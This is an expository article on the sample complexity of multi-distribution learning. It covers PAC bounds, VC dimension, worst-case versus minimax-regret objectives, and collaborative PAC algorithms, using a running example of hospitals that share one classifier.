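# Sample complexity of learning guarantees that hold across many deployment distributions

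## Learning from one distribution and from several

Multi-distribution learning is a branch of statistical learning theory that studies learners that draw training examples from several sources and must return one predictor that does acceptably well on each source. Most of the research is about sample complexity, the number of labelled examples that suffices for such a guarantee. *Collaborative PAC Learning* (Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2017) started the subject with examples such as a group of hospitals that serve different patient populations and want to deploy one classifier for a disease.

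Suppose there are 50 such hospitals, all the same size, and the classifier errs on 2% of their patients overall. It might err on about 2% of patients at each hospital, or it might be wrong about every patient at one hospital and right about everyone else, since each hospital supplies 2% of the patients. A test on the pooled records gives 2% either way. Real cases are usually less extreme. *Tight Bounds for Collaborative PAC Learning via Multiplicative Weights* (Chen, Zhang and Zhou, 2018) gives an example from drug dosing, in which a model predicts patients' responses to a drug from their genomes. The model can have good accuracy across a population, but a company would still want to ensure its accuracy for each ethnic or age group.

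Each hospital is a context, a kind of situation in which people use the model. Theorists represent a context as a probability distribution, and most of their vocabulary comes from the older problem of learning from a single distribution.

### One distribution

A data distribution D is a probability distribution over pairs (x, y), where x is an input, such as a patient's record, and y is the correct label, 0 or 1. D fixes both how often each input turns up and which labels go with it, so two hospitals can differ in either respect. A loss is the charge for a single prediction. In the simplest case it is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and the expected loss of a predictor h is then its error rate:

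err(h, D) = the probability, over a pair (x, y) drawn from D, that h(x) ≠ y.

The learner has access to D only through n examples drawn independently from it. A predictor's empirical error is the proportion of these examples it gets wrong, which the learner can compute for any predictor.

If every possible predictor is a candidate, the number of mistakes on the sample is a poor guide to performance on new cases. A predictor that memorises the sample and answers 0 everywhere else has an empirical error of zero (so long as no input carries two different labels) and may be useless on the next patient. So the theory begins with a hypothesis class H, a set of predictors with which the learner competes. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of neural networks with a prescribed architecture. The obvious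 learning rule is then empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which picks the member of H that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample.

What counts as success? The standard answer is the "probably approximately correct" or PAC criterion, which goes back to Leslie Valiant in 1984 and to earlier work by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. Fix an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ. The learner, having seen its sample, outputs a predictor ĥ, and with probability at least 1 − δ it must be true that

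err(ĥ, D) ≤ (the smallest err(h, D) of any h in H) + ε.

The allowance δ covers the chance that a random sample of patients is badly unrepresentative. The allowance ε is needed because even a representative sample is finite and misses some of the detail in D. The guarantee must also hold for every possible D, since D is unknown. The sample complexity is the smallest n for which some learner can satisfy the guarantee.

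In the realizable setting, some hypothesis in H makes no errors on D, and the learner must achieve an error of at most ε. The agnostic setting, which is more realistic for most practical problems, drops the assumption that such a hypothesis exists. Labels may be noisy, or the true rule may lie outside H, so even the best hypothesis in H may err on 10% or 30% of inputs. The learner only has to achieve an error within ε of that hypothesis's error.

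### VC dimension

Sample complexity depends on how flexible H is. Most interesting classes are infinite, so flexibility is measured by the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, rather than by counting hypotheses. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of assigning 0s and 1s to them, some hypothesis in the class produces that assignment. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

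Suppose the inputs are real numbers and H is the class of thresholds, where each hypothesis has a number t and outputs 1 for inputs at or above t and 0 for inputs below it. Thresholds shatter any single point, because t can go on either side of it. They cannot shatter two points a < b, because no threshold outputs 1 at a and 0 at b, so d = 1. Now suppose each hypothesis outputs 1 inside an interval and 0 outside it. Intervals shatter any pair of points, because an interval can contain both, either one alone, or neither. They cannot shatter three points a < b < c, because an interval that contains a and c also contains b, so d = 2. For classifiers that draw a flat boundary through a space with m input features, d = m + 1. People therefore often treat d as a rough count of adjustable parameters, but the two can differ greatly for other classes.

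VC dimension affects sample size because it limits the number of ways a class can label a sample. The infinitely many thresholds produce only 1,001 different labelings of 1,000 distinct points, out of 2^1000 conceivable ones, and intervals produce 500,501. By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension d produces at most (en/d)^d labelings of n ≥ d points, where e is Euler's number. The proofs use the logarithm of this bound, roughly d log(n/d), in place of the logarithm of the number of hypotheses.

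### The rates, and why the exponent differs

Up to constant factors, the optimal sample complexities for a single distribution are

- (d + log(1/δ))/ε in the realizable setting,
- (d + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic setting.

These are commonly shortened to d/ε and d/ε². As Ben-David and colleagues recount, ERM attains the agnostic rate up to constants. In the realizable setting, ERM and every other proper learner (one that outputs a single member of H) can need an extra factor of log(1/ε). After decades, Steve Hanneke removed this factor in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015), using a learner whose output may lie outside H.

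The difference between 1/ε and 1/ε² will matter a great deal, and it has a simple origin. In the realizable setting one mistake is enough to rule a hypothesis out, because the learner knows that a perfect one exists. Take a bad hypothesis with an error rate of 5%. The chance that it gets through n examples without a mistake is 0.95^n, which for n = 60 is already below 5%. More generally the chance is (1 − ε)^n, at most e^(−εn), so a few multiples of 1/ε examples will expose any one bad hypothesis. To expose all of them together, add up the chances. With N distinguishable hypotheses the total is at most N·e^(−εn), and this falls below δ once n reaches (log N + log(1/δ))/ε. Putting in Sauer's count for N gives d/ε with a stray logarithm. (A rigorous proof has to take more care, because the set of distinguishable labelings itself depends on the sample.)

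In the agnostic setting, a mistake doesn't rule out a hypothesis, because even the best hypothesis makes mistakes. Suppose the best one errs on 25% of inputs and a rival errs on 30%. On 60 examples, the expected counts are 15 and 18 mistakes, and each count fluctuates by three or four from sample to sample, so the rival will often look better. On 2,000 examples, the expected counts are 500 and 600, with fluctuations of about 20, so the difference is clear. If the error rates differ by ε, the gap between the expected counts on n examples is εn, while the fluctuations grow only in proportion to √n. The gap exceeds a given multiple of the fluctuations only when n exceeds a multiple of 1/ε², so halving ε quadruples the number of examples needed.

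*Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet, 2026) gives a formula that covers both cases. Distinguishing an error rate of η from one of η + ε takes about (η + ε)/ε² examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is 1/ε when η = 0 and of order 1/ε² when η is fixed at a positive value such as 25%. With ε = 0.05, the formula gives 20 examples for η = 0 and 120 for η = 0.25.

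The same transition shows up for learning as well as for testing. Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, write τ for the error of the best hypothesis and study how far above τ a learner's error must lie after n examples. Leaving out δ, the unavoidable excess is of order

√(τd/n) + d/n.

If τ is zero, the square-root term vanishes, and setting d/n equal to ε gives n = d/ε. If τ is a constant, the square-root term dominates and n is d/ε². In between, n is about τd/ε² + d/ε. An agnostic problem whose best hypothesis errs on no more than about ε of inputs therefore needs nearly as few samples as a realizable one, and the full 1/ε² dependence comes from the best hypothesis's residual error.

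The factor d is also unavoidable. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves the classical realizable lower bound using a distribution over d + 1 inputs that the class shatters. One input has probability 1 − 4ε, and the other d share the remaining 4ε equally. Because the class shatters the set, the labels of the rare inputs the learner has seen carry no information about the labels of the rest, so it can do no better than guess at random on a rare input it hasn't seen. If it has seen none of them, its expected error is 2ε. To reduce that to ε, it has to see about half of them, which takes at least d/2 draws from the rare inputs. Each example is a rare input with probability only 4ε, so the learner needs on the order of d/ε examples in total.

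### Several distributions

In the setting with several distributions, there are k distributions D₁, …, D_k over the same inputs and labels, one for each context. *Open Problem* (Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao, 2023) gives the learner access to them through k "example oracles". At each step the learner chooses an index i, based on everything it has seen so far, and receives a fresh labelled example from D_i. Sample complexity is the total number of examples drawn from all k distributions. The aim is a single predictor whose worst error over the k distributions is within ε of the smallest worst error that any one hypothesis in H can achieve.

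One simple strategy is to treat each distribution as a separate learning problem and draw d/ε² examples from each, for a total of dk/ε², ignoring a logarithmic dependence on k. These samples are enough to choose the single predictor the learner must output, because the empirical error of every hypothesis in H is close to its true error on all k distributions. The learner can therefore pick the hypothesis whose largest empirical error is smallest. In the realizable setting, the same approach needs dk/ε examples, and the learner only has to find one hypothesis that fits all of them. Blum and colleagues compared their own algorithm with this naive one.

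The other simple strategy is to mix the k distributions in equal shares and learn from the mixture as though it were a single distribution. The error on the mixture is the average of the k separate errors, and since no error is negative, none of the k can exceed k times the average. Learning the mixture to error ε takes no more data than one ordinary learning problem, but it guarantees only an error of at most kε on each distribution. With 50 hospitals and ε = 0.05, that bound is 2.5, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. To guarantee ε on every distribution, the learner must reach an error of ε/k on the mixture. In the realizable setting this takes d/(ε/k) samples, which is dk/ε again.

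Outside the realizable setting, pooling has a worse defect that more data cannot fix. Suppose one hypothesis is perfect at 49 hospitals and wrong half the time at the 50th, and another is wrong on 5% of patients at every hospital. Their average errors are 1% and 5%, so given enough pooled data, ERM will reliably return the first, despite its 50% error at one hospital.

Where the two strategies work, both need k times as many samples as a single problem, a ratio that Chen and colleagues call the overhead. This looks wasteful, because the k distributions share one hypothesis class, and what the learner finds out about the right hypothesis at one hospital may be useful at the next. A rough argument also suggests that far fewer samples could be enough. Finding a good hypothesis takes d/ε² samples. Checking one fixed hypothesis on one distribution takes only about 1/ε², whatever d is, so checking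 it on all k takes k/ε². If the learner could find a hypothesis once and then check it on each distribution, the total would be (d + k)/ε². This is not a proof, because the learner doesn't know in advance which mixture of hospitals to train on, and if a hypothesis fails its check, the learner has to look for another.

For example, let d = 100 (as for a linear classifier with 99 input features), k = 50 and ε = 0.05, ignoring constants and logarithms.

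| Setting | One distribution | 50 distributions, cost dk | 50 distributions, cost d + k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realizable (divide by ε) | 2,000 | 100,000 | 3,000 |
| Agnostic (divide by ε²) | 40,000 | 2,000,000 | 60,000 |

In the agnostic setting, learning each distribution separately takes 2,000,000 examples, or 40,000 from each of the 50 hospitals. If (d + k)/ε² examples were enough, the total would be 60,000, an average of 1,200 per hospital and only 50% more than a single hospital needs on its own. These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors that can be large, so they are not literal sample requirements. The ratio between the two totals, about 33, is more informative, and it increases as d and k grow together.

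No known learner that fixes all its sample sizes in advance avoids multiplying d by k. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao, 2025) lists dk/ε and dk/ε² as the best known sample sizes for such learners, up to logarithmic factors. The central question of the field is whether a learner that chooses its samples as it goes can use about 60,000 examples instead of 2,000,000. The question was still open for the agnostic setting when Awasthi and colleagues posed it in 2023. Later that year, *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) proved that (d + k)/ε² examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors, provided that the predictor may be randomised.

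## What a worst-case guarantee over several distributions says

The sample sizes dk/ε² and (d + k)/ε² refer to the same guarantee, which Awasthi and colleagues write as a single inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must output a predictor ĥ for which

max_i err(ĥ, D_i) ≤ OPT + ε, where OPT = min_h max_i err(h, D_i).

Here i runs over the k distributions and h over the hypothesis class H. The left-hand side is the error of ĥ on its worst distribution. The benchmark, OPT, is the smallest worst-distribution error of any hypothesis in H. In the earlier hospital example, one hypothesis errs on half the patients at the 50th hospital and on nobody elsewhere, while another errs on 5% everywhere. Their worst errors are 50% and 5%, so if H contains only these two, OPT is 5%. With ε = 0.02, the learner's predictor may err on up to 7% of patients at any hospital. The failure probability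 δ covers all 50 hospitals together, so if δ = 0.05, there is at most a 5% chance that the error exceeds 7% at one or more of them.

The same inequality holds for other losses. *On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao, 2022) assumes only that the loss lies between 0 and 1, and lets each distribution have its own loss function. One hospital could assign a loss of 1 to a missed disease and 0.2 to a false alarm, while another could assign 1 to both. The maximum is then taken over losses that may not mean quite the same thing.

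### What the benchmark leaves open

The guarantee is relative to OPT and does not limit how large OPT can be. Noisy labels, a poorly chosen hypothesis class, or disagreement between the distributions can each make OPT large.

Suppose two hospitals see the same kinds of patients but use different diagnostic criteria, so that they label 20% of patients differently. Each hospital could have its own perfect classifier, but a shared classifier must mislabel every disputed patient at one hospital or the other. Its two error rates therefore add up to at least 20%, so at least one of them is 10% or more, regardless of how much data is available. If the hospitals disagreed about every patient, OPT would be at least 50%, and labeling patients by coin toss would satisfy the guarantee.

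The guarantee therefore doesn't give an absolute error rate on its own. We can get one by assuming realizability, which sets OPT to zero, or by testing the finished predictor on about 1/ε² fresh examples from each distribution.

The guarantee also doesn't protect individual inputs, because err(ĥ, D_i) is an average within one distribution. If ĥ has a 5% error rate at a hospital, its errors may include every patient there with some rare condition. The hospital's average can hide these errors, just as pooling records across hospitals can hide a high error rate at one hospital. Treating each age and sex group within a hospital as a separate distribution extends the guarantee to those groups, but it increases k. Researchers study large families of overlapping groups separately, under the name multi-group learning.

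### Mixtures

The inequality does cover more than the k distributions on the list. Suppose a clinic takes patients from all the hospitals, with a share λ_i coming from hospital i. The clinic's distribution is then a mixture of D₁, …, D_k, and the error of any fixed predictor h on it is

λ₁·err(h, D₁) + … + λ_k·err(h, D_k).

If a predictor's error is at most OPT + ε on each distribution, it is also at most OPT + ε on every mixture of them, because the error on a mixture is a weighted average of the individual errors and can't exceed the largest. For example, if a predictor has error rates of 2%, 4% and 10% on patients from three hospitals, its error rate is 4.2% at a clinic that gets 50%, 30% and 20% of its patients from those hospitals. Whatever the shares, the clinic's error rate can't exceed 10%, and it reaches 10% only when every patient comes from the third hospital.

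In federated learning, a central server trains one model on data that stay on many devices, such as phones, and the devices that contribute most may not be typical of later use. *Agnostic Federated Learning* (Mohri, Sivek and Suresh, 2019) gives the example of a training population made up mainly of expensive phones, 70% of whose owners are engineers or other technical users, while most phones belong to a population in which only 5% of owners are technical users. The developer doesn't know what mixture of populations will use the model, so Mohri and colleagues minimise the largest loss over all possible mixtures.

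To protect against changing shares, the guarantee uses the same bound, OPT + ε, for every mixture, but some hypothesis may do far better than OPT on a particular mixture. In the earlier example, two hospitals disagree about 20% of patients. If 99% of the clinic's patients come from the first hospital, a classifier that follows that hospital's criteria errs on 0.2% of them, whereas the guarantee allows an error rate of at least 10%. If the developer can rule out some mixtures, Mohri and colleagues' formulation lets them restrict the guarantee to a smaller set, which can lower OPT.

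A mixture also changes only how much weight each original distribution gets, not the distributions themselves. If the third hospital starts to see older patients, its new distribution usually won't be a mixture of the original ones, so the guarantee won't apply to it without further assumptions.

### When one distribution is noisy

Suppose an unreliable test at hospital A gets 40% of the labels wrong at random, so every predictor errs on at least 40% of A's cases. Hospital B has clean labels, and H contains a hypothesis that makes no errors at B and achieves the 40% minimum at A. OPT is therefore exactly 40%. A second predictor does equally well at A but is wrong about 40% of the patients at B. Its worst error is also 40%, so it satisfies the guarantee even with ε = 0, although the first hypothesis is better at B and no worse at A.

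That example works only if the two hospitals see different patients. If they see the same kinds of patients, each mistake at B carries over to A, where it raises the chance of a wrong answer from 40% to 60%. A predictor that errs on 25% of B's cases then errs on 45% of A's, which still passes with ε = 0.05.

The guarantee merely permits these predictors, and a sensible learner might avoid them. But sometimes the exact minimiser of the worst-case loss also does poorly on the clean distribution. Mohri and colleagues give an example with only one possible input, whose label is always 1 under D₁ and is 1 half the time under D₂. The predictor assigns a probability p to the label 1, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the label that occurred. Training on an equal mixture gives p = 3/4, with expected losses of 0.288 on D₁ and 0.837 on D₂. The worst-case loss is smallest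 at p = 1/2, where the expected loss is 0.693 on both. Mohri and colleagues use the example to show that pooled training has a worst-case loss 0.144 higher than this minimum, even with unlimited data. However, moving from p = 3/4 to p = 1/2 raises the loss on D₁ by 0.405, and the predictor then does no better than a coin toss there, even though the label is always 1.

In the experiments of *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (2019), worst-case training with the usual log loss concentrated almost entirely on difficult topics such as long news stories. Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, consider a data source with bad cameras. Its loss is always the highest, so the learner in effect optimises for that source alone, and small gains there can come with much worse performance on all the other sources.

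### Subtracting each distribution's own best error

An obvious repair is to measure each distribution against what is possible on that distribution. The regret, or excess risk, of h on D_i is

err(h, D_i) − (the smallest err(h′, D_i) of any h′ in H),

and the learner now looks for the hypothesis whose largest regret is smallest. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, gave this objective its name. The language-modelling work of 2019 had already used a similar correction, subtracting a baseline loss for each topic.

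The predictor that errs on 40% of hospital B's patients has a regret of 40% there, while the good hypothesis has zero regret at both A and B, so minimax regret distinguishes the two. In the example with one input, the lowest possible losses are 0 on D₁ and 0.693 on D₂. Setting p = 4/5 minimizes the larger of the two regrets, and again gives fairly high probability to the label that never varies on D₁. The losses are then 0.223 and 0.916, each 0.223 above its minimum.

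If a single hypothesis is the best in H on every distribution, its regret is zero on all of them, and a learner that gets within ε of the smallest possible regret is within ε of the best possible result on each distribution. This is a much stronger guarantee than coming within ε of OPT. But when the best hypotheses differ, subtracting each distribution's best loss can lead the learner to choose a worse hypothesis. Agarwal and Zhang illustrate this with three hypotheses and two distributions (the loss of 0.51 stands for any value slightly above 0.5).

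| Hypothesis | Loss on D₁ | Loss on D₂ | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| f₂ | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| f₃ | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Minimax regret selects f₂ because its loss on D₁ is 0.01 lower than f₃'s, even though its loss on D₂ is 0.90 and f₃'s is only 0.40. This happens because f₁, which is useless on D₂, is perfect on D₁, so f₂ and f₃ both have a large regret on D₁. Agarwal and Zhang themselves think f₃ is arguably the right choice here.

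Słowik and Bottou treat worst-case loss and minimax regret as two cases of one problem, minimising the largest value of err(h, D_i) − r_i. Equal constants r_i give the worst-case loss, and setting each r_i to the lowest achievable error on D_i gives minimax regret. Other values are possible, and choosing them means deciding which differences in performance are acceptable, which isn't a mathematical question. Słowik and Bottou recommend first finding the best achievable performance on each distribution and checking whether it is good enough, because no choice of constants can beat it. This check matters for the source with bad cameras, because regret subtracts the cameras' effect from the score but the people in front of them still get poor predictions.

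The learner has to estimate these lowest errors. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, estimate them by running a separate learner on each distribution. For convex losses, the total stays at about k·log k/ε² samples, the same order as for worst-case loss, but for classes of VC dimension d, competing with each distribution's own optimum can require more samples.

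*Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) proposes a cruder remedy, which keeps the raw errors but replaces the largest one with the average of the several largest. One very noisy hospital then has less influence on the result, but each hospital is less protected. If the five worst hospitals have an average error of 5%, one of them could still have an error of 25%.

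### One predictor or one for each source

Blum and colleagues distinguish centralised learning, in which the learner returns one predictor for all k distributions, from personalised learning, in which it may return a separate one for each. The hospitals that deploy a common classifier are their example of centralised learning. In their example of personalised learning, branches of a department store pool their sales data to work out which items each branch should sell.

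Personalisation removes conflicts between distributions. The two hospitals with different diagnostic criteria can each have a perfect classifier, and the 10% floor disappears. But this works only if whoever uses the predictor knows which distribution the input came from. A hospital knows this about its own patients, but the information may not be available to an app that people use at home. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, assume that every training example has a group label but that the model isn't given the label at test time.

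Adding the source as one more input turns personalised learning into an ordinary learning problem. The enlarged class contains every way of picking one hypothesis from H for each source, so it has VC dimension dk, and the standard bounds again grow with the product of d and k. Any saving has to come from what the distributions have in common. Hanashiro and colleagues, for instance, assume that one classifier in H is the best possible on all k distributions. In one version of their problem, the k predictors are still compared with OPT, the worst-case error that a single hypothesis could achieve, and in another each is compared with the lowest error on its own distribution.

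Personalised learning is also easier to analyse. When Awasthi and colleagues posed the centralised agnostic problem as open in 2023, they could already prove a bound of (d + k)/ε², up to logarithmic factors, for the personalised problem. They attributed the difficulty of the centralised problem to trade-offs between distributions, since the learner has to combine hypotheses that are each nearly optimal on a different distribution.

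### Names and neighbouring objectives

The same minimax formula has several names because separate communities arrived at it independently. Blum and colleagues introduced collaborative PAC learning in 2017, for the case where one hypothesis is correct on every distribution. Mohri and colleagues introduced agnostic federated learning in 2019. Sagawa and colleagues introduced the name group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) but credit the setting to earlier work, including the language-modelling paper. In 2022 Haghtalab and colleagues treated the three as one problem, which they called multi-distribution learning.

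The benchmarks differ slightly because Haghtalab and colleagues formulate group DRO with a convex set of models, which can include random mixtures of hypotheses. Suppose H contains only two hypotheses, one that is always wrong on D₁ and always right on D₂, and another that does the reverse. OPT is then 100%, but choosing between the two with equal probability for each prediction gives an error of 50% on both distributions.

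Min-max fairness uses the same formula, with D_i as the overall population restricted to people in demographic group i. In an example from Słowik and Bottou, ordinary training gives a linear classifier that is correct for 97% of a majority group and 58% of a minority group. Minimising the worse of the two losses raises the minority's accuracy to 82% and lowers the majority's to 83%. Mohri and colleagues call their version "good-intent fairness" and note that the minimax objective doesn't correct discrimination reflected in the training data. If the salaries in that data reflect discrimination against women, a predictor that reproduces them has a low loss for women as well as men.

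In most of the older literature on distributionally robust optimization, the guarantee instead covers every distribution within a fixed distance of a single distribution P. An f-divergence measures how much the probabilities of existing inputs change. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move between inputs, so the set also includes distributions that put probability on slightly altered inputs. The learner needs data only from P and doesn't have to name the contexts in advance. In multi-distribution learning, it needs data from every D_i, but these distributions can be arbitrarily far apart.

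A ball around P can also contain implausible distributions, and Sagawa and colleagues prefer groups because training may otherwise optimise for such a distribution. Suppose the set contains every reweighting that at most doubles the probability of any patient. A classifier with a 10% error rate then has a worst-case error rate of 20%, whichever patients it gets wrong, because the worst reweighting doubles the weight of its mistakes. Minimising this worst case therefore picks the same classifier as minimising the average error. If the set is instead a list of hospitals or groups, the worst-case error depends on which of them the mistakes fall in.

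Domain generalisation aims for good performance on a domain from which the learner has no examples, such as a 51st hospital. The 50 known hospitals are evidence about how hospitals differ, but the learner also needs an assumption that connects them to the new one. The minimax formula contains no such assumption, so it covers the 51st hospital only if that hospital's distribution is a mixture of the other 50.

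## Collaborative PAC learning: when one classifier is right everywhere

The factor of k is easiest to avoid in the realizable setting, where some hypothesis f* in H labels every patient correctly at every hospital. Blum and colleagues showed in 2017 that (d + k)/ε examples are enough in this setting, up to logarithmic factors. Their overhead, the number of examples divided by the number needed for a single distribution, is logarithmic in k, provided k is not much larger than d.

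### Solving half the distributions at a time

Their simplest algorithm repeats three steps.

1. Mix the unsolved distributions in equal shares, draw enough examples to learn the mixture to an error of ε/4, and take any hypothesis f in H that fits them all. (At least one does, namely f*.)
2. Test f on fresh examples from each unsolved distribution separately.
3. Assign f to every distribution where it passes, remove those distributions, and go back to step 1 with the rest.

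The error of f on the mixture is the average of its errors on the unsolved distributions. If half of them or more had errors above ε/2, the average would exceed ε/4, so fewer than half do. This is an instance of Markov's inequality. Each round therefore solves more than half of the remaining distributions, although the learner can't tell which ones without testing.

The test takes about ln(k/δ)/ε examples from each distribution and passes f if its error on them is at most 3ε/4. With that many examples, f almost certainly passes if its true error is at most ε/2 and fails if it is above ε. In between, either result is acceptable, because a pass is still correct and a failure only sends the distribution on to the next round. The number of examples doesn't depend on d because f is fixed before the test, but it does assume clean labels. Hanashiro and colleagues analyse the same halving scheme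 with noisy labels, where testing takes many more examples.

After r rounds fewer than k/2^r distributions remain, so log₂ k rounds (rounded up) are enough to solve them all. Each round spends about d/ε examples on learning, for a total of d·log k/ε. The number of tests shrinks from round to round, and k + k/2 + k/4 + … is less than 2k, so testing takes about k·log(k/δ)/ε in all. The sum is

(d·log k + k·log(k/δ))/ε,

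with a further factor of log(1/ε) on the first term. This is Õ((d + k)/ε). To keep the overall failure probability below δ, the learner divides δ among the learning and testing steps of all the rounds, which only affects the logarithms.

### A run with eight hospitals

Let k = 8 and ε = 5%. The first hypothesis must have an average error of at most 1.25%, so its eight error rates add up to at most 10 percentage points. Suppose it errs on 0.2% of patients at each of hospitals 1 to 6, 4% at hospital 7 and 4.8% at hospital 8. The first six pass. Hospitals 7 and 8 are within the 5% limit but above the 3.75% pass mark, so suppose they fail. In the second round the learner trains only on these two hospitals, and the new hypothesis's error rates there add up to at most 2.5 points. Neither rate can exceed 2.5%, so both hospitals pass and the run ends.

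In the slowest possible run, three hospitals remain unsolved after the first round, one after the second, and none after the third. No more than three can remain after the first round because four errors above 2.5% would add up to more than 10 percentage points.

The table compares the number of samples needed by this slowest run and by separate learning, for d = 100 and ε = 0.05. The counts include the factor of 4 from learning to ε/4 but omit all other constants and logarithms.

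| Hospitals | Separate learning | Rounds | Halving: learning | Halving: testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16,000 | 3 | 24,000 | 240 |
| 50 | 100,000 | 5 | 40,000 | 1,840 |
| 1,000 | 2,000,000 | 9 | 72,000 | 39,700 |

With eight hospitals, halving needs more examples than separate learning. With 50 it needs fewer, and with 1,000 it needs roughly an eighteenth as many. The testing column is too low, because it allows only 20 examples per test, which is too few to distinguish an error rate of 2.5% from one of 5%. But the trend is right. Going from 8 hospitals to 1,000 multiplies the number of examples by 125 for separate learning and by less than 5 for halving.

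Hospitals may care more about how many patient records they share than how many they label. *Communication-Aware Collaborative Learning* (Blum, Heinecke and Reyzin, 2020) replaces the first step with a form of boosting that runs across the hospitals. The hospitals still label about as many examples, but the number they transmit falls from about d·log k/ε to d·log k·log(1/ε). The reduction is largest when the hospitals want a very accurate classifier, meaning a small ε.

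### From many predictors to one

The halving algorithm is a personalised learner. In the run above, it gives hospitals 1 to 6 one hypothesis and hospitals 7 and 8 another. Letting the hypotheses vote would produce a single classifier, but it can fail for hospitals that passed early. The learner stops sampling from a hospital once it passes, so hypotheses from later rounds may be wrong about most of its patients. If a hospital passes in the first of five rounds, the four later hypotheses could outvote the one that is accurate for it.

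The learner also cannot just pool its data and return any hypothesis in H that fits, because Blum and colleagues prove that this can take on the order of dk/ε examples. In their construction, each hospital has d rare conditions of its own, the correct answer is always 0, and H contains every function that outputs 1 on at most d conditions. If the learner has seen fewer than half of the conditions at some hospital, H contains a hypothesis that fits all the data but is wrong about every condition the learner missed there. The learner therefore has to see at least half of the conditions at every hospital.

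Their algorithm keeps sampling from every hospital and makes sure that most of the hypotheses are good at each one. The learner counts how many hypotheses have failed at each hospital, groups the hospitals by this count, and draws a full training sample from each group. The next hypothesis has to fit all of these samples, so it fails at no more than an eighth of the hospitals in any group. After a number of rounds proportional to log k, at each hospital more than 60% of the hypotheses have an error of at most ε/6, and the learner returns the majority vote of all the hypotheses.

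The vote is wrong about a patient only if at least half of all the hypotheses are wrong. Even if the maximum 40% are bad and all of them are wrong, another 10% must come from the good 60%, which is a sixth of the good hypotheses. Each good hypothesis errs on at most a fraction ε/6 of patients, so a sixth of them can be wrong together on at most a fraction ε. The vote therefore meets the guarantee, and it avoids the dk/ε obstacle because it usually isn't a member of H.

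This raises the overhead from ln k to ln² k, because there are about log k rounds with up to log k groups in each, and every group needs its own sample of size d/ε.

### Weights instead of groups

*Improved Algorithms for Collaborative PAC Learning* (Nguyễn and Zakynthinou, 2018) and the paper by Chen and colleagues, also from 2018, independently removed the extra factor. Both replace the groups with multiplicative weights. Every hospital starts with a weight of 1. In each round the learner draws one sample from a mixture of the hospitals in proportion to their weights, fits a hypothesis, tests it at every hospital, and doubles the weight of each hospital where it fails. Boosting algorithms such as AdaBoost reweight individual training examples in the same way, whereas these algorithms reweight whole distributions and collect new data each round.

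In the version by Nguyễn and Zakynthinou, the learner fits the mixture so accurately that the hospitals where the hypothesis fails hold at most an eighth of the total weight. Doubling their weights therefore increases the total by a factor of at most 9/8. A hospital where e hypotheses have failed has a weight of 2^e, which can't exceed the total, so after t rounds

2^e ≤ k·(9/8)^t.

The left side doubles with every failure, while the right side grows slowly, so no hospital can have many failures. With k = 8, the algorithm runs for 15 rounds, and the total weight is at most 8·(9/8)^15, or about 46.8. Five failures give a weight of 32 and six would give 64, so each hospital has at most five failures, and at least 10 of the 15 hypotheses are good there. The majority vote is wrong only if at least eight hypotheses are wrong, and at least three of those must be good ones. If ε = 5%, a good hypothesis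 errs on at most 0.83% of patients, so the vote errs on at most 10 × 0.83%/3, or 2.8%.

One sample per round replaces up to log k samples, so learning now takes d·log k/ε examples, as in the personalised algorithm. Testing is still too expensive when k is close to d. Each round takes about k·log k examples to test every hospital reliably, against only about k to learn the hypothesis. Both papers therefore use cheap tests, which take a constant multiple of 1/ε examples per hospital and give the wrong answer up to 1% of the time. To compensate, the algorithm runs for more rounds, and the proofs show that occasional mistakes rarely spoil the final vote. Chen and colleagues obtain a total of

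(ln k + ln(1/δ))·(d + k)/ε,

up to a constant. The bound by Nguyễn and Zakynthinou has an additional ln(1/ε) on the d term, because they use ordinary ERM in each round, while Chen and colleagues plug in Hanneke's optimal learner for a single distribution.

The constants in the proofs are very large. The 15-round example requires the learner to fit each mixture to an error of ε/96. Even ignoring the data used for testing, this algorithm uses less data than separate learning only when there are more than about 6,000 hospitals. Chen and colleagues' improved algorithm runs for 2000·ln(k/δ) rounds, or about 10,000 for eight hospitals and δ = 0.05. They did not try to optimise these numbers in the proofs, and used about 10·log k rounds in their experiments.

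Those experiments used decision trees on small public datasets, such as 19,020 simulated telescope events, divided into 4 to 12 distributions. For each method, the researchers recorded the smallest number of examples that kept the worst error below ε in at least 90 of 100 runs. When they split the telescope data at random into ten parts, simple pooling needed the fewest examples, as expected when the distributions are nearly identical. When one distribution differed sharply from nine identical ones, pooling did badly and multiplicative weights did well. Multiplicative weights also beat the 2017 algorithm in almost every other comparison, while the 2017 algorithm sometimes needed slightly more data than pooling. The results are now mainly of historical interest, but they illustrate that adaptive methods help when the distributions really differ.

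### Why the logarithm remains

When k and d are equal, no algorithm can avoid an overhead of order ln k. Blum and colleagues prove this with an example in which each hospital has one rare condition of its own. The condition affects either a fraction 2ε of the hospital's patients or none, with equal probability. The correct label for each condition is random, and H contains every way of labeling the k conditions, so d = k. All other patients have the label 0.

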